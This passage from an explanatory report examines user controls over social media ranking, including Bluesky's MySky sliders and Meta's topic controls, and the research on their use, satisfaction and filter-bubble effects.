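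The third ranking slider, "Politics", has a default of 1.0 and concerns a topic rather than a value. Someone who enjoys heated arguments about football but is tired of elections would need this slider, not the constructive one.

Finally, MySky penalizes repeated authors and topics so that one prolific account or news story does not take over the feed. A weighted sum alone cannot prevent this. A "Why Am I Seeing This?" panel shows where a post came from and how each part of the ranking affected its position, according to *MySky*, which Stray wrote for the developers of AT Protocol, the open technology behind Bluesky.

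### One value with many parts

MySky has only one slider for a value, and that value combines several qualities. According to *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026), reasoning, personal experience, curiosity, compassion and respect raise a post's rating, while generalisation, scapegoating, moral outrage and toxicity lower it. The ratings build on classifiers from Perspective, the tool that Gobo used for its rudeness slider.

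The designers want "constructive" posts to include angry ones and strong disagreement if these help people understand each other across a divide. But moral outrage counts against a post, so an angry post has to make up for that in some other way. In effect, the user decides only how much of the researchers' formula to apply. The researchers have fixed how its parts combine, so a user who likes both personal stories and moral outrage can't ask for them together.

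A single slider is easier to understand than 19, and participants in the X experiments recognised their settings more often when they had changed only one. But MySky users cannot yet ask for more humour or fewer posts about achievements. Stray wrote in September 2026 that an LLM scorer would soon rate posts against a description in the user's own words.

### What 60,000 daily users means

Stray reported in *GreenEarth is now MySky* (August 2026) that the MySky feed had more than 60,000 daily active users, far more people than have taken part in any trial of value sliders. Researchers were not paying these users per session. The feed had grown despite its original name, GreenEarth, which led most people to think it was about climate change.

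Stray's announcement does not report how many people have moved a slider, where they set it or whether they are more satisfied. Any of the 60,000 who have never opened the panel are using weights that the researchers chose. For them, MySky is much like the bridging rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, except that they can leave it at any time.

A feed's popularity is poor evidence of demand for sliders, because another Bluesky feed, based entirely on likes, has evidently attracted an audience of a similar size. Willison (2026) describes this feed, called For You, which is run by one developer. It finds people who like the same posts as the user and recommends other posts they have liked. About 72,000 people use it, though that may not be a daily count, so the two feeds' totals aren't strictly comparable.

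Both feeds show that some people will look for an alternative. Bluesky makes this unusually easy by offering thousands of feeds, although *Taking control of your timeline* explains that new users start with only two, "Following" and the algorithmic "Discover". Bluesky has since introduced Attie, an app that builds a feed from typed instructions. In *Bluesky leans into AI with Attie, an app for building custom feeds*, Perez compares using it to chatting with any other AI chatbot. Attie's users don't need to write code, but they still have to want a different feed enough to ask for one.

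In *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms*, Stray (2026) says that the algorithm has to be one people want to use and promises open data within the limits of privacy. The project could therefore publish better figures on MySky, such as anonymized slider settings.

### Topic controls on the large platforms

Meta has introduced several controls with confusingly similar names. The first on Threads was Dear Algo. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) announced it in February for the United States, New Zealand, Australia and the United Kingdom. A user writes a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and makes a request, such as to see more posts about podcasts, and the feed changes for three days. Others can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds.

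A public request is easy to copy, but a user may not want colleagues to know, for example, that they are avoiding posts about pregnancy. Threads added the private version, Your Algo, on 16 June, according to Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution*.

Instagram's version, Your Algorithm, shows users a list of topics inferred from their activity, and lets them add or remove topics. Instagram began testing it on Reels, the app's short videos, in October 2025, then extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and later to the main feed, according to Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*.

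Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, explains how the list works in a post that Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* reproduces. Ranking systems have long used embeddings, which place similar posts close together. For instance, a photo of an actor's outfit is close to a video of the actor's stylist discussing menswear. Previously, the software could use these positions only as numbers. Now an LLM can name a cluster of nearby posts, for example "men's fashion", and the user can read and delete that name.

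A list like this suits topics better than values. Deleting "football" would probably remove the jokes about a match along with the rants. Mosseri wrote in June that topics were only the start and that Instagram was working on requests for "different moods or vibes", which would be much closer to values.

Facebook went further on 13 October by letting people describe what they want to a chatbot. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, reports that the tool covers the main feed and Reels. After a user marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked about it. This deals with a problem in the Pilot trial, where people could reject a post but not say why.

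TikTok offers Manage Topics and keyword filters, Trattner (2026) notes in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*. Substack, the newsletter platform, added its own dials in October, and Substack's *You told us you wanted more control over your feed* (2026) presents them as a way to see more or less video, mute words and give priority to long articles. Here is how the main controls compare:

| Control | How the user makes a request | What it mainly changes |
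|---|---|---|
| Dear Algo (Threads) | Public post | Topics, for three days |
| Your Algo (Threads) | Private request | Topics, for one, three or seven days |
| Your Algorithm (Instagram) | Editing a list | Topics |
| Your Algorithm (Facebook) | Editing a list or typing to a chatbot | Topics, and possibly other qualities |
| Manage Topics and keyword filters (TikTok) | Topic settings and chosen words | Topics and words |
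| Content preferences (Substack) | Dials and chosen words | Formats and words |
| MySky (Bluesky) | Sliders | Sources, engagement, constructiveness and politics |

Facebook's chatbot is the hardest to classify. Someone can type "funnier posts" as easily as "more baseball", but the chatbot may accept the request without fulfilling it. To provide funnier posts, the software would have to rate posts for humour, or at least find a cluster that consists mostly of jokes.

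Meta's *User Control* lists older settings for hiding posts that contain chosen words, limiting sensitive content, refusing recommended political posts, pausing suggested posts for 30 days and switching to a chronological feed. The sensitive-content setting is the closest to a value slider because it covers how graphic a post is as well as its subject. The word filter is much cruder. In Meta's example, a vegetarian hides suggested posts that mention "meat", which would presumably also hide posts about giving up meat.

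### When requests and clicks disagree

None of these controls replaces engagement ranking. Trattner, who researches recommendation systems for news, writes that Facebook's recommendations can respond to an instruction within the same session, but that Meta combines the instruction with the signals it already has. Facebook therefore weighs a request against what the user has recently watched and liked.

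A user's request may also lose influence over time. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* that an interest added on Facebook gets extra weight only for a limited period. Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* quotes Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, as saying that engaging with many of the posts requested through Dear Algo should teach the main algorithm to keep showing them.

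On Threads, a stated preference applies for a few days, and after that the user's behaviour largely decides whether it lasts. This makes sense for a temporary request, such as more basketball during a final, and it keeps aspirational requests from filling a feed with posts the user never reads.

A request that expires works badly for people who made it because they disliked where their clicks were leading. Trattner gives the example of someone who spends two weeks reading about an illness while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring, but the feed may keep showing posts about the illness. If the reader asks for fewer of them and the request expires after three days, the two weeks of clicks are still on record. The reader may also open one of the remaining posts out of worry, which the software could count as renewed interest.

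In October 2022, Meta introduced "Show more" and "Show less" buttons on Facebook, which it later renamed "Interested" and "Not interested" (Meta, *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed*, 2022). An engineering post published the same day as the announcement describes people who like a post and then ask to see less of that kind. Meta treats this as useful information that likes alone would not provide.

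### Whether "not interested" buttons work

Meta (2022) explained that its models get billions of examples from likes and other interactions, but got far fewer from the new buttons. The company therefore trained a model to predict what people would say if they used the buttons. One press can then affect many later posts, but only if the model correctly predicts which of them the user would also reject.

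Under X's formula, pressing "not interested" could have a real effect that the user never notices. In the example from the first section, a political argument scored 0.42 and a joke scored 0.17. Suppose the user marks a similar argument "not interested", and the model's estimate of the chance that they will reject this one rises from zero to 0.4%. At the August weight of −43.2, the argument loses about 0.17 points and falls to 0.25, which is still above the joke. If the estimate rose to 0.6%, the argument would fall to 0.16, below the joke.

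Users have long complained that such buttons do nothing. In its 2022 study of YouTube's controls, the Mozilla Foundation titled the chapter on users' accounts "Nothing changed". Accounts like these show that people were frustrated, but not whether the buttons worked, because users can't see the feed they would have had without pressing them. A user who presses a button ten times and still gets two unwanted videos a day might otherwise have had four.

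An audit can supply the missing comparison if volunteers install an extension that sends every button press to the platform for half of them and secretly blocks it for the other half. The button's effect would be the difference in how many similar posts the two groups then received. Researchers would need to repeat this for each control, because we can learn little about Facebook's chatbot in 2026 from a result for YouTube's buttons in 2022.

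There is still little independent evidence on the newer tools. Cameron Moy, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, reviewed the controls on the five platforms most popular with teenagers: YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and Facebook. The Annenberg School for Communication summarised the work in November 2026 in *"Levers of Control" Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media*. Moy found nine common types of control, which varied widely between platforms and were quite limited, and wrote that there is "little understanding" of how platforms label content or how the tools alter feeds.

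A topic control can work only on posts that the platform has labelled correctly. A teenager who asks for fewer dieting videos may still get ones labelled as fitness. Moy's review covers what platforms offer but does not measure how many teenagers use the controls or how the controls affect their feeds.

### How many people use the controls

Published usage figures are scarce for the large platforms too. Neither Meta's announcement of Dear Algo nor its list of user controls says how many people use them. In June 2026, Mosseri showed prototypes that would let people open Your Algorithm by pulling down the feed or swiping up on a video. The aim was to make it central to Instagram rather than a setting, according to The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026). This is an indirect sign that use may be low, since a company would have less reason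 to make this change if most people were already finding the menu.

Use was also low in the small studies. About a quarter of MovieLens users ever switched algorithms, and the seven people with the manual version of Compass changed an existing preference only once between them. Neither study is similar enough to Instagram to predict the rate of use there, but both suggest that designers can't count on people returning to a settings page.

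Some people may ignore the controls because they want something else. The most popular comments on Mosseri's post asked Instagram to show posts from the accounts people follow. Commenters are not a representative sample, and Meta already offers a chronological feed of followed accounts. But a topic list does not meet that request, even if it is easy to open. MySky's source sliders come closer because they let a user raise the share of posts from followed accounts and still get recommendations.

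Companies also have mixed reasons to promote these tools. Social Media Today points out that recommendations keep people watching Reels for longer, so letting users interfere with them is a risk for Meta, but Mosseri argues that giving people more say is good for Instagram's business. Both could be right, depending on what users request. Asking for more videos about a favourite hobby may lengthen a visit, while asking for fewer videos that are hard to stop watching may shorten it.

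The people who build the controls may feel this pressure personally. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI), which studies the design of feeds, found that companies often tie employees' performance measures to engagement. A team judged this way would have reason to drop a control that users liked but that reduced their time on the app. KGI calls engagement the dominant approach, but Substack says it judges its feed by whether people find writers they will stick with and ideally pay for, so shorter visits may hurt it less.

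### Why use is not satisfaction

Even complete figures on use would not show that a control makes people more satisfied, because the people who adopt a control are mostly those who want one. Suppose 1,000 people try a new set of sliders. The sliders work well for 200 of them, who rate their feed 9 out of 10. The other 800 are disappointed, rate it 4 and go back to their old feed. The average rating in a survey of current users would be 9, but the average for everyone who tried the sliders would be 5.

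The bias can also go the other way, because people who are unhappy with their feed have the most reason to look for a control. If their average rating of the feed rose from 4 to 6 after they used the control, while people who never used it gave their feed a 7, comparing the two groups would make the control look harmful.

Low use does not show that a control has failed. A control that only 2% of people use could still be very valuable to them, such as someone recovering from an eating disorder who needs to avoid posts about weight loss.

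A platform could avoid this problem by randomly choosing who receives a prompt to try the control. Suppose that 20% of people with the prompt use the control, compared with 5% of those without it, and that average satisfaction is 0.03 standard deviations higher in the prompted group. If the prompt affects satisfaction only by getting people to use the control, that gain comes from the extra 15% who used it. Dividing 0.03 by 0.15 gives an average benefit of 0.2 standard deviations among the people the prompt persuaded. The estimate would not apply to people who would have used the control anyway or to those who ignored the prompt.

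Such an experiment has to be large because most people in both groups behave the same way. By the standard formula, detecting a difference of 0.03 standard deviations with 80% probability takes about 17,400 people in each group. Instagram could easily recruit that many, and MySky could just about do so if more than half of its daily users answered a survey.

Researchers could also use MySky to test whether slider positions reflect what people want or just the starting positions, by randomly giving new users different starting weights, for example 0.3 for "Constructive" in one group and 0.7 in the other. If both groups ended up near 0.6 after a month, that would be good evidence of a real preference. If they stayed at 0.3 and 0.7, the default would have mattered more than users' freedom to change it.

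## Effects on what users are exposed to and on public debate

A feed can satisfy its user and still have drawbacks for that user or for other people. Values correlate with political views, so someone who lowers the weight on a value may unintentionally see fewer posts from political opponents. Kolluri and colleagues call the possible result a "values-based filter bubble".

### How a value can act as a political filter

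In Schwartz's theory, tradition belongs to the conservation group of values, which tends to appeal to conservatives, while universal concern (equality and justice) tends to appeal to liberals. Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, found a similar pattern on Reddit. They used trained classifiers to rate posts and comments from 11,616 communities, and traditional values were more prominent in communities linked to conservative American states. This correlation between places does not show how many conservative posts a "Tradition" slider would move up or down a feed.

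Suppose a user who grew up in a strict religious family is tired of reading about customs and sets "Tradition" to −1. The inventory contains 200 posts. Each post expresses at most one of the two values below, all posts that express a value have the same rating for it, and X's order mixes the kinds of post evenly.

| Posts | Conservative, political | Liberal, political | Not political |
|---|---|---|---|
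| Whole inventory | 40 | 40 | 120 |
| Expressing "Tradition" | 24 | 8 | 8 |
| Expressing "Universal concern" | 4 | 20 | 16 |
| Top 20 with both sliders at 0 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Top 20 with "Tradition" at −1 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Top 20 with "Universal concern" at 1 | 2 | 10 | 8 |

Users can change the political balance of their feed without mentioning politics. Turning "Tradition" down halves the number of conservative posts near the top. Turning "Universal concern" up does the same and also brings in six more liberal posts, so a positive weight can tilt a feed more than a negative one.

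The way the software rates posts can make the imbalance worse. In the system by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, an attack on religious customs gets 0 for "Tradition". If a user turns "Tradition" down, the attack stays where X put it while posts defending those customs sink, which leaves the user with one side of the argument. A classifier that looked only for the subject of tradition would make a different mistake, because it would treat attacks and defences alike. In Borenstein and colleagues' data, the communities where tradition was most prominent included one for atheists as well as one for religion.

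Borenstein and colleagues therefore trained a second model to judge whether a post supports or opposes a value. A feed could use both models' ratings, but even people find stance difficult to judge. Two annotators agreed only moderately on posts' stances until they discussed their differences.

People do choose settings like those in the example. Of the 44 people who had Alexandria's full library, 18 turned down "Adherence to norms", and participants in Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' second experiment used the sliders to raise values such as tolerance more than values such as tradition. But neither team reports how the settings changed the political balance of people's feeds.

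### Whether control narrows the news people see

Harambam and colleagues (2019) argued that user control would instead encourage people to explore beyond their known interests and make recommendations more diverse.

*How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (Liu, Shivaram and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 102 American voters. Each person read and voted on 30 political articles in about an hour. Half could only vote articles up or down. The other half also had two sliders for each of 11 topics, such as abortion and taxes, one for how much of the topic they wanted and one for the political stance of the articles on it.

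Every article had a rating from −2 (extreme liberal) to 2 (extreme conservative), based on its source. The researchers looked at the 200 articles that the system ranked highest for each person, before the session and after it, and measured two things:

- **Extremeness** is the average distance of the ratings from zero, ignoring which side they are on.
- **Diversity** is 1 if all five ratings are equally common and 0 if every article has the same rating.

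A feed can become less extreme and less diverse at the same time. For example, a feed that contains only centrist articles scores 0 on both measures.

| Average change during the session | With sliders | Votes only |
|---|---|---|
| Extremeness, everyone | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| Extremeness, feeds that started low | +0.15 | −0.12 |
| Extremeness, feeds that started in the middle | −0.43 | −0.12 |
| Extremeness, feeds that started high | −0.40 | −0.01 |
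| Diversity, everyone | −0.17 | −0.16 |

People with sliders made larger changes. Those with extreme feeds made their feeds more moderate, while those with moderate feeds made theirs somewhat more extreme. Liu and colleagues suggest that users may be looking for a "sweet spot".

Diversity fell by almost the same amount in both groups, so on average the sliders neither widened nor narrowed the range of political views. The paper's abstract presents the loss of diversity as a trade-off for moving towards the centre, but it also occurred among people without sliders.

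The results for extremeness are less certain than those for diversity. Dividing each group into three left only about 17 people in each part, and none of the differences between the groups meets the paper's stricter threshold for multiple tests. The fall in diversity meets that threshold in both groups.

The design of the sliders may also have limited diversity. People could set only one political stance per topic, so they could ask for centrist articles on taxes but not for a mix of liberal and conservative ones. Because the sliders were openly political, people knew what they were changing, so the study is better evidence about deliberate steering than about accidental effects, such as losing conservative posts after turning down "Tradition". The closest evidence on stated wishes more generally comes from the simulated feed by Milli and colleagues, which became less partisan mainly by dropping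 tweets from the other political side.

### Engagement ranking narrows feeds too

Kolluri and colleagues reply that engagement ranking already creates filter bubbles and gives users no explicit controls for leaving them. A user who can see that the weight for "Tradition" is set to −1 can at least reset it to 0.

Recent evidence supports the first part of this reply. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X in the weeks after the 2024 American election. An LLM controlled each account and reacted to posts according to a fixed description of an imaginary person. They compared each account's engagement-ranked "For You" feed with its chronological feed of posts from the accounts it followed.

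In the engagement-ranked feed, left-leaning posts were 17% less common for right-leaning accounts, but right-leaning posts were 22% more common for left-leaning accounts. Many of those extra posts may not have helped left-leaning users understand the opposing view, since toxic posts were also 80% more common in their feeds.

These percentages are relative to a small base. Left-leaning posts made up 6.5% of the chronological feeds across all accounts, so a 17% cut would remove about one post in 90. The accounts were also new, and an LLM may not engage with posts as a person would.

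The second part of the reply, that visible weights offer a way out, depends on people using the weights. In an experiment with 248 participants, Moeller, Löecherbach and colleagues gave people explicit controls in a news recommender. The controls made people feel more in control but no more satisfied, and people used them sparsely. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by sending people to the sliders after every five articles and after three consecutive down-votes. Outside the experiment, people would probably adjust the sliders less.

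Users also have to notice that their feed is narrow. In Liu and colleagues' study, people without sliders generally agreed that they had seen diverse articles, but agreed much less after seeing a chart of the articles' political ratings. Value sliders don't provide such a chart, so a user can see that "Tradition" is set to −1 but not that the number of conservative posts has halved.

It is less clear how much a narrow feed harms public debate. Stray and colleagues cite a Facebook experiment in which showing people less content from politically like-minded sources had no effect on polarisation. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of mathematical models, reports that personalisation tends to increase polarisation in the models, but that the outcome depends on the algorithm and the model's assumptions about how people change their minds.

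### Remedies and their price

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far users can change a value's share of their feed, with the limits based on the feeds of the whole population. For example, if "Tradition" made up at least 5% of the feed for 90% of people, a user who set it to −1 would still get one such post in every 20.

In the worked example, this limit would raise the average number of conservative posts in the top 20 only from 2 to 2.5, because the post it restores may not be conservative. An upper limit of 40% of the feed for "Universal concern" would raise that average to 3.5 and lower the average number of liberal posts from 10 to 5.5. Limits on positive weights may therefore protect variety better than limits on negative ones. They are also easier to justify, since nobody has to see a post they have asked to avoid.

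A lower limit has drawbacks for some people. Someone who has left an abusive religious community may have good reasons to want no posts praising its customs, and the software cannot distinguish this person from one who just dislikes disagreement. The limits would also depend on the whole population's settings. If many people turned "Tradition" down, its lower limit would fall too, and would protect the value least when it was disappearing from most feeds.

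They also suggest looking for posts that express values whose weight the user has lowered but that people on both sides appreciate. Showing these posts overrides the user's request, but the user is more likely to tolerate them. The nearest thing to a test is the ranking by Stray and colleagues that replaced political posts with ones an LLM predicted both parties would value. On its own, that ranking did not significantly reduce polarisation. It would probably also favour uncontroversial posts over a small group's complaint that neither party wants to hear.

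Two of the other rankings in that experiment did reduce polarisation significantly. Moving bridging posts up and toxic posts down reduced it by 0.042 standard deviations, and adding news reduced it by 0.044. Adding news also made people's reported experiences worse, so users may not choose a ranking for themselves even if it slightly improves relations between the parties.

Prompts restrict users the least, because users can ignore them. A prompt might suggest an unfamiliar source, or warn that a new setting will halve the number of conservative posts. To give such a warning, the software would have to rate posts for their politics as well as their values. Liu and colleagues describe the evidence on encouraging people to leave their filter bubbles as mixed, and mention that such encouragement may backfire. But the study they cite for this is about exposure to partisan news from the other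 side, and its title says that backfire effects were scarce.

### When somebody else sets the weights

All these remedies limit only what users can do. But a platform could use the same software to apply one weight to everyone, and a government could pressure the platform to do so. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues raise this danger and promise to discuss safeguards, but the limits they propose apply only to users.

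A platform would not need a large weight to suppress a post, since Narayanan's simulation suggests that a modest cut in visibility can greatly reduce a post's reach. Users might not notice the change, as Piccardi and colleagues' experiment with hostile posts suggests. LLMs have also made this kind of control easier. A censor once needed a list of forbidden words or a team of readers, but a model can now down-rank posts that show "disrespect for national institutions" from a one-sentence definition.

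Defaults give platforms a milder form of the same power. Instagram once limited political content unless users changed a setting. Users from different political camps accused Meta of suppressing content, while the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the setting as a step towards user control. Both descriptions are reasonable, because people could change the setting but Meta had chosen the weight for anyone who never found it.

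Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a platform has tilted its feed on purpose. Morosini and colleagues found that X's ranking amplified right-leaning posts for accounts on both the left and the right, which suggests a general tilt rather than personalisation. But such a tilt could result from what people click on rather than from a decision at X. They add that outsiders cannot answer such questions from X's published code without the trained model and the data it runs on, so independent audits are still necessary.

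Weights that apply to everyone can also change what people write. Stray and colleagues expect that if widely used algorithms favoured constructive posts, politicians, journalists and other prominent users would adapt. Their experiment could not measure this because it changed the feeds of only a few thousand people. Weights applied to everyone could therefore improve or damage public debate much more than any trial has shown. User-set weights would probably have a weaker effect, since a writer can't please readers who want different things.

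A platform could reduce the danger by listing its own weights beside the user's and letting users set the platform's weights to 0. A government could still keep a weight secret, but an undisclosed weight would be easier to recognise as an abuse.

### Who defines and maintains a shared library

Even when users set every weight, somebody else decides what the values mean. *Whose Values?* gives its model a definition of "Tradition" that covers family customs as well as religious ones, so the user in the example would see fewer posts about grandparents' recipes. Other definitions would be more contentious. For instance, people who disagree about affirmative action are likely to disagree about which posts express "Equality".

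Kolluri and colleagues imagine a "marketplace of values", in which people and communities propose values and others subscribe to them. Bluesky already lets people do something similar with whole feeds, and Popowski and colleagues note that some of these feeds have tens of thousands of users.

Kolluri and colleagues describe two ways to run such a library, both borrowed from open-source software. A steering committee could check each proposal for accuracy and appropriateness, which would maintain quality but give a small group power over what users can ask for. Alternatively, the library could accept anything that did not break a set of rules. This would be more open, but users might have to choose between a dozen versions of "Equality", and a campaign group could give a partisan filter a harmless name. The researchers leave open who should moderate the library and who should decide when to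 merge similar values.

A committee would also need members from outside the United States. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues warn that LLMs may over-represent Western values when they rate posts, and a committee made up only of Americans might not notice this.

Maintaining Alexandria would take a lot of work. Checking all of its values the way Kolluri and colleagues checked 12 of them would take about 11,700 human ratings, and the maintainers would have to repeat at least some of the tests whenever they changed the model. A new model or definition for a value could also reorder the feeds of everyone who had set a weight for it, even if they had not moved a slider. The maintainers could keep the old version running until each user had seen and accepted the change, but old models do not stay available forever.
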